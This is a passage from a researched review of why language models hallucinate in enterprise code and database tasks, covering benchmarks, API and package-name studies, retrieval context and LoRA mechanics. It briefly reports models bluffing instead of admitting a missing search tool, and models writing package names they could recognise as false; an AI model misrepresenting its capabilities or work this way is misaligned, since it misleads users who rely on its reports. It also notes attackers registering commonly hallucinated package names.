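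A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to that situation. The model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but has no working search tool. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so the test can't show how much grading alone contributed. The result does suggest that a developer can greatly reduce this kind of bluffing without giving up reasoning.

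### Familiar names and the default refusal

Interpretability researchers, who study the activity inside models, have proposed a mechanism that may determine whether a model answers or declines. They look for features, which are patterns in this activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) studied Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models and found some features that respond to the names of athletes, films, cities and songs the model has facts about, and others that respond to unfamiliar names. Artificially strengthening the "unknown" features made the chat model refuse questions about things it knew, while strengthening the "known" features made it invent facts about things it didn't know. The researchers had found these features in the base model, which suggests that in post-training the model learned to refuse by using a signal it had already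 developed in pretraining.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a sport.

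The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave a famous one he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model lacked the fact it needed to answer.

Something similar may happen with the ledger library. Public code is full of invoices and ledgers, so a request about this library could look familiar even though the model has never seen it. That would explain why the model writes `markPaid()` without a warning. But these experiments dealt mainly with people, places and published works, and they don't show that the same features govern private code. The default refusal complicates the claim that post-training rewards guessing, since post-training apparently taught these models to decline as well.

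### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, scores knowledge and guessing separately. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Its hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. A model with a rate of 10% gives a wrong answer to one in ten of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

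When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

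Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score imply that it got about 22% of all questions wrong, or roughly 70% of those it did not answer correctly. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Which of these two leading models looks better still depends on the choice of grading rule that Kalai and colleagues describe. Fable 5.1 leads by about nine points if only right answers count, and Carbon leads by eight if a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds.

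A low hallucination rate does not by itself indicate a good model, because a model can reach one by declining to answer almost every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* board.

OpenAI's recent figures also show improvement, but they are harder to interpret because the company revised them after publication. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours. The same revision lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%, and OpenAI kept changing the metric afterward. OpenAI said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the available models' performance. Astra's rate is well below Sol's in both versions, so the ranking is more reliable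 than the exact rates.

Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's announcement, that the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra had an error rate of 16.7% on a different internal test run at low reasoning effort, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. According to the Astra system card, Astra also made substantially fewer errors than Sol in a test on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI warns that error rates on such difficult cases should not be read as rates in everyday use.

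For a company with private code, the hallucination rate matters more than accuracy, because the model will rarely have the right answer. If the AA-Omniscience rates carried over to 1,000 private methods that neither model could name, Carbon would invent about 110 names and Fable 5.1 about 690. The rates may well not carry over, because coding requests differ from factual questions, which can be answered with a short reply such as "I don't know". An engineer who asks for code that closes an invoice expects a working program, and a model trained on coding tasks was mostly rewarded for writing one.

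## Third explanation: the model is given poor or missing context

According to this explanation, models hallucinate in enterprise tasks mostly because the software around them fails to provide the facts, even though they have the skill to answer. A newly hired engineer knows no more about the ledger library than the model does, but can still write `invoice.settle()` on the first day because a colleague points to the right file.

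Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, give this argument a formal basis. Let X be the request, Z the facts that the answer needs but the request leaves out, and Y the right answer, so that Y = h(X, Z) for some fixed rule h. If different values of Z lead to different right answers for the same request, a model that sees only X must sometimes be wrong. For a given request x, its chance of error is at least

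1 − max p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer, and the maximum runs over all possible answers. Supplying Z removes this minimum error. Singh and colleagues also consider a system in which a small language model only interprets the request, while ordinary code looks up the facts and applies the rule. They prove that this system errs no more often than the language model misinterprets the request. But the proof assumes that the lookup always returns the relevant facts, and real lookups often don't.

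### One phrase, two meanings

Suppose someone at a company asks how many active customers it has. Sales counts everyone who placed an order in the past twelve months, which gives 5,000. Finance counts only customers who paid an invoice in the past 90 days, which gives 3,200. If 60% of the people who ask work in sales and the rest work in finance, a model that sees only the question will be wrong at least 40% of the time, however well it writes database queries. Both queries run without an error, so a finance manager who receives 5,000 gets no warning that it is the sales count.

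*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from private data warehouses, describes a real case in which a user asks about rooms in the "Stata building". The table of rooms identifies buildings only by a key. To find the right key, 32, the model has to look in a second table and recognise the building under its full name, the Ray and Maria Stata Center.

### From the question to the answer

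A typical retrieval system cuts the company's documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a question arrives, the system converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds those passages to the model's context before the model answers.

The request about active customers can go wrong at any step. Finance may never have written its definition down, so no search will find it. Or finance may have written it down using the term "paying accounts", and the search ranks a sales newsletter higher because it repeats the words "active customer". A better search might return both departments' definitions, leaving the model to choose between them with no information about which department the user works in. It might also return a finance policy from two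 years ago, when the cut-off was 180 days. Even with the current policy in its context, the model may write a query that counts twelve months of orders.

These faults need different fixes. A better search engine can't supply a definition nobody wrote down, and it may retrieve an obsolete one more reliably. In *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, an account from inside the accounting and consulting firm, Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues list insufficient retrieval, superseded rules and misread policies among the sources of hallucination. They attribute outdated references to stale data rather than to the model.

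### Missing context and misused context

If poor or missing context were the only cause of hallucination, a model given the right text would rarely hallucinate. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by sorting questions according to whether the context contained enough information to answer them. For example, a passage saying that Ali lives in Paris is not sufficient to name the country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

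The definition requires only that the context support a plausible answer, even a false one, so finance's obsolete policy would count as sufficient. Joren and colleagues chose this definition because a system in use has no answer key. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether each question's context was sufficient, after finding that it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

They then tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 27B on about 1,450 questions from three public datasets. On one dataset, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context. The models were more accurate when the context was sufficient, but even then they usually gave a wrong answer more often than they abstained. Some failures involved combining several facts or doing arithmetic.

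With insufficient context, the larger models still answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly. They had often learned the answer in training, and some questions were easier to guess because they had only two possible answers. A company can expect fewer correct answers to questions about its private facts, which a model's general knowledge rarely covers.

Adding documents also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is desirable, because the documents answered many of the questions. But all the models gave wrong answers in many cases where the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence, but they did not test this directly.

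*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of commercial legal research products. The researchers put 202 questions to three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, all of which retrieve documents before answering. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters had said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so that they could not select the ones that produced errors, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but lacked the necessary citations.

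| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Contributing causes, as a share of hallucinated answers:* | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

The causes overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents, but they failed in different ways. Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" using a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. Westlaw's tool more often had relevant documents and misread them. In one answer, it attributed the defendant's position to the court, although the passage it cited made clear whose position it was. Ask Practical Law AI said that a standard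 still applied in abortion cases, although all three articles it cited discussed the Supreme Court's reversal of that standard, and one mentioned the reversal in its title.

Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool. The division is approximate, because Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool retrieved but not which passages reached the model. They ran the tests between March and May 2024, so the error rates are out of date, but the distinction between failing to find a source and misreading it still matters for newer systems.

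### Database queries

More recent evidence comes from text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Researchers usually run the query and check whether it returns the same result as one written by an expert.

An early pilot shows how much a model depends on context. *Making LLMs Work for Enterprise Data Tasks* (Demiralp, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 37 questions about the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's own data warehouse, which has 99 tables, and checked only whether it chose exactly the right tables. GPT-4 never did so without context. It succeeded 40% of the time with the table definitions and 48% with past queries as well, a difference of about three questions. On Spider, an older public benchmark, it chose the right tables 42% of the time without context, which the researchers attribute to its having seen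 the benchmark in training.

Several of the same researchers then built BEAVER, which has 9,128 questions about 812 tables from three private warehouses. Only 254 questions come directly from real query logs. The rest recombine patterns from those logs, and experts checked them. Chen and colleagues have since revised the paper to include newer models. They tested these with ReFoRCE, an agent that explores the database, generates several candidate queries and takes a majority vote. It got 10.8% of questions right with GPT-5.2 and 11.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models date from 2025, and the best current ones may well do better.

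The researchers also measured how much correct hints would help. The next table gives ReFoRCE's averages over seven models. Every column of results except the first shows F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a query leaves out something it needs or includes something it doesn't.

| Hints supplied | Right result | Tables | Columns | Links between tables | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 70.1 | 61.6 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
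| Tables, columns and links | 18.9% | 91.3 | 82.1 | 71.9 | 23.9 |
| All of these, plus company facts and a breakdown of the query | 25.9% | 91.9 | 83.4 | 75.7 | 27.1 |

Telling the models which tables and columns to use doubled their accuracy, which supports the third explanation. But even with all the hints, about three quarters of the queries still failed. The filter scores fit the explanation especially poorly, because they rose by less than seven points even though the hints included facts such as the key for the Stata building. The scoring method may partly account for the small rise, since two correct queries can express the same filter differently.

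Much of the difficulty comes from the complexity of the queries. Without hints, ReFoRCE correctly answered 32.0% of simple questions that required company knowledge, but only 7.2% of complex questions that did not. Expert queries in BEAVER are long and often have several layers of nesting, and a model can have every relevant fact and still combine them incorrectly.

Many of these failures are ordinary bugs rather than hallucinations. Chen and colleagues examined 275 queries that were wrong despite the hints and classed 46.8% of the errors as analytical or structural, such as grouping rows at the wrong level or using COUNT where the question called for SUM. A programmer could fix most of these without learning anything new about the company. Another 35.2% of the errors involved the wrong tables, columns or links, and 18.0% involved missing or incorrect filters.

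Wrong columns made up 12.5% of the errors, but the paper does not separate invented columns from real ones that were the wrong choice. Invented columns are probably a small part of the total, because an agent can read the database's error message and try again.

*Spider 2.0* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 632 tasks on realistic databases, with questions drawn from public tutorials and forums. OpenAI's o1-preview originally solved 21.4%. In an analysis of 300 sampled examples, faulty data analysis made up 35.5% and column errors made up 16.6%, again without a separate count of invented columns. The success rate was 11.5% on tasks that required an external document and 26.6% on the others. The models usually explored the database sensibly but failed to turn the document's requirements into SQL. Tasks with documents may also have been harder in other ways.

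Scores have since risen sharply. On XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard for a 547-question version, the baseline agent with o1-preview scores 23.58% and the top system scores 90.31%. The entries for Claude Sonnet 4 are more informative because they hold the model constant. It scored 25.78% with the baseline agent, 38.39% with a second system and 61.43% with a third. The model's weights were presumably the same each time, so the software around it more than doubled its score. Better context may not explain the whole gain, because the software may also do other things, such as check candidate queries.

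XLANG Lab published the leaderboard's answers in December 2024, which lets developers tune their systems to the test. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) also reports annotation errors in 62.8% of this version's questions. If that rate applies to the questions behind the current scores, only 37.2% are sound, and the top system must have matched the official answers to flawed questions that make up at least 53% of the benchmark. Its score is therefore poor evidence that a company could expect nine right answers in ten.

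BEAVER's lower scores are probably closer to what a company would see on complex analytical questions, but its annotators deliberately removed ambiguity from the benchmark's questions. A request for "active customers", for example, would have come with a definition. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization for Multi-Agent Natural Language to Code* (2026) cites LinkedIn's experience that ambiguous requests and changing schemas cause problems in production that benchmarks do not capture.

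A company's past queries may record its definitions. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) tested two ways of supplying these definitions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 BEAVER questions. Short reference cards made from old queries did about as well as the raw queries, and using both scored highest. However, using both also gave the model more text, and the sample was too small to establish whether differences of this size were real.

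### Incident counts

Benchmarks measure errors on selected questions, so records of failures in actual use would complement them. ChatSee, a company that monitors AI agents, published a count of such failures in July 2026, *New Research Finds Enterprise AI Failures Are Shifting Beyond Hallucinations*. On its website, *AI Runtime Feedback for Enterprise AI Systems*, the company reports that hallucination accounts for under 10% of enterprise AI failures, based on more than 10,000 events in over ten industries.

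ChatSee has a commercial interest in this result. It sells monitoring and argues on its website that the main problem is now "runtime control" rather than model quality. The count also depends on what the company classifies as a hallucination. ChatSee lists a label outside the seven that a system allows as a separate type of failure, although making up a label is much the same error as making up a method name. Shoeibi and colleagues at EY use a much broader definition that includes answers based on outdated documents. The same incidents could produce very different percentages under the two definitions.

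ChatSee's figure also depends on which failures are detected. Software can easily record malformed output and missing workflow steps, but a wrong customer total may go unnoticed for months. Even a perfect count would give hallucination's share of failures, not how often it occurs, and that share can fall simply because agents have started failing in new ways. The figure is a reason to consider other causes when an agent misbehaves, but it is weak evidence about how often models hallucinate.

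### Whether the model could have noticed

One objection to this explanation is that a model that lacks the facts does not have to answer. It could ask whether the user wants the sales team's figure or the finance team's. Joren and colleagues similarly say that a model should ideally answer when it has enough information, and otherwise abstain or ask for more. According to this objection, poor context is at most half of the cause, and training that rewards guessing is the other half.

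The objection is convincing when the gap is visible. If the search returns nothing about active customers, or returns two incompatible definitions, the model has enough information to recognise the problem. The objection is weaker when the search returns an obsolete policy that looks complete, because a careful reader would trust it too. Someone then has to correct the document, since having a second model check the answer may not be enough. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software vendor FlowX.AI, points out that when retrieval returns a confidently worded but wrong passage, the checking model may accept the same falsehood.

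A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would also withhold the many answers that models get right without sufficient context. Joren and colleagues therefore combined a label for whether the context was sufficient with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. A simple statistical model turned these two signals into a risk score, and the system withheld the riskiest answers. For commercial models, the method requires only text, so it works with black-box access. On one dataset, it improved the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers by over 5% compared with using the model's own estimate alone, when the system answered about 70% of the questions. It gave no benefit for Gemma 27B on the dataset where that model was right only 18.4% of the time.

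A system can refuse often and still answer questions it should have refused. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the legal questions, largely because it searched a narrower collection of documents than the other tools. Nearly half of its remaining answers were hallucinated.

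## Whether supplying the missing facts stops hallucination in software tasks

The three explanations imply different results when a model receives the facts it lacked. Suppose an engineer pastes the ledger library's list of methods into the request. If the model wrote `markPaid()` only because it had never seen `settle()`, it should now be as reliable on the company's code as on popular public code. If it still invents names, missing facts were only part of the cause. Researchers have tried versions of this test on one company's internal project, on little-used cloud services and on libraries too new for the models to know.

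### One company's internal code

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind BEAVER, report the most direct test in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*. They collected 200 code snippets from an internal Huawei project. Half called a function from a third-party library, and half called one that belonged to the project. Four open-weight models, two sizes each of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, had to fill in the call.

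On average, the models hallucinated 12.75% of the third-party calls and 85.25% of the project-specific ones. The larger models did only slightly better than the smaller ones, as the first explanation predicts. The same was true of two of Huawei's own models, which the researchers tested on 109 more samples from internal projects. The model with 11 billion weights hallucinated 85.5% of calls, and the one with 34 billion 84.5%.

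The researchers then tested the project-specific calls with four kinds of context:

1. the unfinished code alone
2. similar snippets from the project, which a keyword search retrieved
3. files from the project, included at random
4. a reference that gave the model valid APIs

Random project files worked better than the keyword search. The API reference also helped, closing a little over half of the gap between project-specific and third-party calls, but the models still hallucinated 44% of calls on average.

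The same paper includes an example, from a public Java project, of how search results can mislead a model. The unfinished function has to check whether a simulated character will react to an event, and the correct call is `willReact()`. The search retrieved a snippet that used `setReact()`, and CodeLlama-7B wrote `getReact()`. That name was plausible because Java methods are often named in get and set pairs, but the class has no such method.

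The 44% includes errors other than made-up names. Chen and colleagues count three errors as API hallucination: calling an API that does not exist, misusing one that does, and passing the wrong arguments. By this measure, `invoice.close()` would be a hallucination even if the ledger library had a `close()` method that did something else. Such cases were probably common, since the measured hallucination rate on public Java projects was still 10 to 29% with MARIN, the paper's own remedy, which restricts a model to names that are valid in the project.

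The study also covers only one project and four models, each with at most 13 billion weights and well behind current systems. The models had to complete a call, so they could not abstain. The difference between 12.75% and 85.25% is far too large to be due to chance, but neither figure is a good estimate for a model that a company would rent today.

### Common and rare cloud functions

Researchers can vary a model's exposure more gradually by comparing functions that appear more or less often in public code. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) built CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks that each require a function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code for training models. To check an answer, they made a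 dummy function with the same parameters as the real one and tested whether it accepted the model's call.

| Times the function appears in The Stack v2 | Valid calls, GPT-4o | Valid calls, StarCoder2-15B |
|---|---|---|
| 101 or more | 93.7% | 88.8% |
| 11 to 100 | 78.7% | 57.3% |
| 0 to 10 | 38.6% | 24.7% |

GPT-4o was a leading commercial model at the time, so the problem extended beyond small open models. Just over half of its failures on the rarest functions were calls to functions that do not exist, so it invented a function in about a third of those tasks. In another third of the failures, it passed invalid arguments to the right function. Models sometimes made this mistake on common functions too. For example, CodeGemma-7B passed `LifecycleHookToken` to an Amazon function whose real parameter is `LifecycleActionToken`.

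The researchers then gave StarCoder2-3B documentation for the right function. Without documentation, 41.8% of the model's calls were valid across all tasks. Giving it the function's name alone raised this to 52.7%, and giving it the name with a list of parameters raised it to 86.8%. The rest of the documentation added only two more percentage points. This suggests that a short, accurate list of function signatures may help a company's model nearly as much as full manuals.

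This is a much larger improvement than in the Huawei study, probably in part because the task was easier. The documentation described a single function, and it was always the right one, so the model did not have to choose. When Jain and colleagues simulated a search that returned one document and found the right one only half the time, the results for GPT-4o were much worse:

| | No documentation | Search that is right half the time |
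|---|---|---|
| Common functions | 93.7% | 54.6% |
| Rare functions | 38.6% | 47.9% |
| All functions | 66.4% | 51.5% |

GPT-4o lost far more on the functions it already knew than it gained on the ones it didn't. Jain and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant documents distracting the model from what it had learned in training. They reduced the losses by retrieving documentation only when the model's first attempt called a nonexistent function or showed low confidence, which raised the share of valid calls to 74.6%. A mediocre search should do less harm on purely private code, where the model has little relevant knowledge to lose. But most company code mixes private and public functions, and a search that helps with `settle()` could introduce an error in the database call on the next line.

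### Complete specifications for unfamiliar libraries

Companies rarely let researchers publish their code, so two studies from 2026 use recent public libraries instead. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ndonnx, which works with arrays of numbers, and numba-cuda, which programs graphics processors. Both first appeared in 2024. The researchers selected models whose training data was unlikely to include the library versions used in the study. Programmers wrote 356 tasks, most of which require several of a library's functions, and tests to check the answers.

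In the paper's oracle condition, the prompt contains an exact specification of every function the task requires, which is the best result a search through the documentation could return. The researchers also counted calls to non-existent functions separately from other errors, which the Huawei study did not do. The next table gives averages for three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

| | ndonnx, no specifications | ndonnx, all specifications | numba-cuda, no specifications | numba-cuda, all specifications |
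|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library calls to functions that do not exist | 26.3% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| Required functions that the model used | 21.1% | 46.9% | 26.1% | 52.6% |
| Tasks solved with one attempt | 19.9% | 40.3% | 11.6% | 18.7% |

Supplying the specifications eliminated nearly all the invented functions in the ndonnx code and most of them in the numba-cuda code, but the models still used only about half of the functions they needed and failed most of the tasks. The code still had ordinary bugs, in the sense used earlier. In one case, a model called `ndonnx.where()` with a condition but without the two values to choose between, although the prompt listed all three arguments. In another, it skipped a conversion that the specification required.

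This probably explains much of the 44% in the Huawei study. A model given a correct reference may stop making up names but still use the real ones badly. Both problems matter to a company that wants working code, but only the made-up names are hallucinations.

However, the low rates of invention come from favourable conditions. The prompt stated that the listed functions were all the task needed, which discouraged the model from trying others. A company usually can't guarantee that its retrieval system has found every function a task needs. The three ordinary retrieval methods in the study found only 4 to 23% of the required functions. With the simplest of these methods, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 15.0% of ndonnx tasks, compared with 20.4% without any documentation.

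Larger models still had trouble even with the specifications. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, improved from 27.2% to 37.9% on ndonnx and from 30.0% to 39.0% on numba-cuda when given them. In *Learning from Execution*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave other models the documentation required for the same tasks. On ndonnx, Qwen3-32B improved from 24.3% to 51.5% and GLM-4-Plus, a commercial model, from 34.9% to 56.2%. On numba-cuda, documentation added less than five percentage points for either model. The researchers found that many of the numba-cuda tasks already contained enough clues for the larger models to rely on their general knowledge of graphics programming.

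In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model hallucinated a function even though it had been given the documentation. Asked to smooth a series of numbers by averaging each one with its neighbours, it called `ndx.average()`, which was not in that documentation. NumPy, the most popular Python library for arrays, does have a function called `average()`, and the model had probably learned that name so well that it used it anyway. Li and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so the example shows only that a model can sometimes use a familiar public name instead of following the supplied facts.

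### Invented packages

A larger body of evidence concerns packages, the libraries that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can look up whether a package exists, so researchers can check millions of names automatically. These studies can't measure knowledge of private code, but they test how models handle public facts that are hard to remember.

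Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. They collected package names from installation commands in the code and by asking each model which packages were needed. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. Attackers can exploit these errors by publishing malicious software under a name that models often invent, so that developers who follow a model's advice install it.

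All 16 models in the study hallucinated more often when the prompt concerned a question or package that had become popular in the past year, which fits the first explanation. Outdated knowledge accounted for few of the invented Python names, since only 133 of about 76,000 belonged to packages that had since been deleted. Confusion between languages accounted for more, as almost 9% of the names were real JavaScript packages.

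The researchers also asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages, mixing real names with invented ones. Three were right more than 75% of the time about names they had generated themselves, and GPT-4 Turbo did best, at around 90%. The fourth, CodeLlama, accepted most names as valid. The other three often had enough information to recognise a false name but had still written it. This fits the second explanation, although it doesn't show that training rewards caused the behaviour. All four models would probably do worse on private code, because the real names there are as unfamiliar to them as invented ones.

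Retrieval helped only partly. Spracklen and colleagues searched a database of popular packages and added the five most relevant descriptions to each prompt. CodeLlama-7B's hallucination rate fell from 26.3% to 13.4%, but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's fell only from 16.1% to 12.2%. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar effect across eight models, some very small, with the share of Python package names that did not exist falling from 24.7% to 11.5%. In both studies, the retrieved suggestions might not include the package the task required.

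More recent models do much better than the open models of 2024, but not clearly better than the best commercial models of that year. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave Spracklen and colleagues' prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. The rate for the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 was 4.80%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared in this group.

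The comparison across years is rough because Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements rather than asking the models for a list. Import names can differ from package names. A Python programmer writes `import yaml` but installs PyYAML, so a check that ignores the difference would treat correct code as a hallucination. Churilov made this mistake in earlier versions of the paper, and the rates fell by about a fifth after Churilov corrected it and checked every name against the live registries.

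GPT-5.4-mini's results also depend on how one treats refusals. It declined or returned no usable code in 31.5% of cases, so it had the lowest share of responses containing an invented package, 2.15%, even though it had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned. It ran at its lowest reasoning setting, which may have affected both figures.

All five models invented 104 of the same package names. One explanation Churilov suggests is that tutorials and forum posts refer to packages by informal names, which then end up in every vendor's training data. In that case, the training data contained relevant but misleading text, and adding more of it would not help. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which used prompts from real chatbot conversations, found by contrast that newer models mostly made isolated mistakes and that module names appearing in hundreds of snippets were always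 real. The two findings may be compatible, because shared errors were easier to detect in Churilov's much larger sample.

### Calls to missing tools

An agent normally receives a description of every tool it may use. If it then calls a tool that isn't on that list, the call contradicts its context, and a lack of information about the available tools can't be the reason. Tool calls therefore come close to testing whether a model still hallucinates when it has a complete and accurate reference.

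The experiments by Yin and colleagues, described earlier, show that a complete list is not always enough. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B hallucinated almost nine times as often when it had an irrelevant tool as when it had none. This resembles the result with irrelevant documentation on CloudAPIBench. Some of these hallucinations may have been calls to the irrelevant tool, which would be misuse of a real tool. Either way, having a tool to call seems to have made the model more likely to act.

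The closest result for a 2026 frontier model is the sharp drop in bluffing that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra when its search tool was missing. But that test measures whether a model admits it can't search, not whether it invents a tool's name or passes a parameter the tool doesn't accept. For parameters, the closest evidence is still that GPT-4o passed ill-fitting arguments to rare cloud functions.

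### Predictions, results and a missing experiment

Each explanation made a prediction that these studies can at least partly check.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The facts were missing from training | Models hallucinate more about rare or private functions, and a correct reference stops it | The first part held at Huawei and on CloudAPIBench. Specifications removed most invented functions in small models, but not all |
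| Training and grading reward guessing | Models write names that they could have recognised as false, and invent less when abstaining costs them nothing | Three of four models could usually recognise their own invented packages. The API studies did not give credit for abstaining |
| The context was poor | Good documents help and irrelevant ones hurt | Both happened, but models with every specification they needed still failed many tasks |

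On this evidence, small models invent private functions mainly because they lack the relevant facts. The case for the second explanation is weaker here than in the reward experiments, largely because the API studies gave the models no reason to abstain. The third explanation accounts very well for the harm from bad searches, but less well for the bugs that remain when the context is complete.

It is unclear whether the gap between public and private APIs has narrowed. The only study here that measured it directly, at Huawei, used models now several generations old. The 2026 studies of unfamiliar libraries also relied mostly on older or smaller models. Churilov tested newer models, but the leading vendors have since released stronger ones, and the packages in that study were on a public registry. Frontier models have improved so much at programming that they would probably misuse a documented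 function far less often than DeepSeek-V3 did, but that is no reason to think they can guess an undocumented one.

The missing experiment would test a current frontier model on private code that its vendor has never seen. It would compare requests that include no reference, the correct reference or an irrelevant one. In half the trials, the researchers would tell the model that "I can't find this function" is an acceptable answer and that a wrong name is worse. They would separately count invented functions, real functions used wrongly and abstentions.

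If the model almost never invented functions when given the correct reference, a company could concentrate on its documentation and search. If it also stopped inventing them without a reference once it was allowed to abstain, the guessing would be mostly due to incentives, and a line of instructions would prevent much of it. If it still invented functions in both cases, as with `ndx.average()`, the likely cause would be patterns learned from public code.

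A company could run this experiment with black-box access. It could take 200 past changes to its own code, remove one internal call from each and ask the model to fill the gap under each condition. If the model invented functions in 5% of cases, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish that result from a rate of 44%.

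## Obstacles to fine-tuning: access to the weights

A company with black-box access can put `settle()` in the context of every request, but it would need fine-tuning to make the model use the name reliably without that context. Even LoRA, the cheaper method, needs the original weights, so a company that rents a model can fine-tune it only if the vendor will run the training.

### Why LoRA needs the original weights

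Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Suppose a model's layers pass on lists of 4,096 numbers. One of its matrices, W, may then have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

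At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as W, but training sets only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the 16.8 million in W. The method assumes that the adjustment a new task requires is simple enough to fit this form. A higher rank allows more complicated adjustments, but the number of values to train grows in proportion to the rank.

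Training usually starts with B at zero, so the model first behaves exactly as before. For each example, the software runs the whole model and measures its loss, meaning how badly it predicted the correct text. It then calculates how the loss would change if each number in A and B were slightly larger. These rates of change are the gradients, and training moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation, known as backpropagation, starts at the model's output and works back through the layers. For a single example it gives

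gradient for B = g(Ax)ᵀ

gradient for A = Bᵀgxᵀ

Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer, g is the gradient at the layer's output, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Computing x and g requires the frozen weights, even though W appears in neither formula. The earlier layers produce x, and the software finds g by carrying the error back through every later layer, using each layer's weights.

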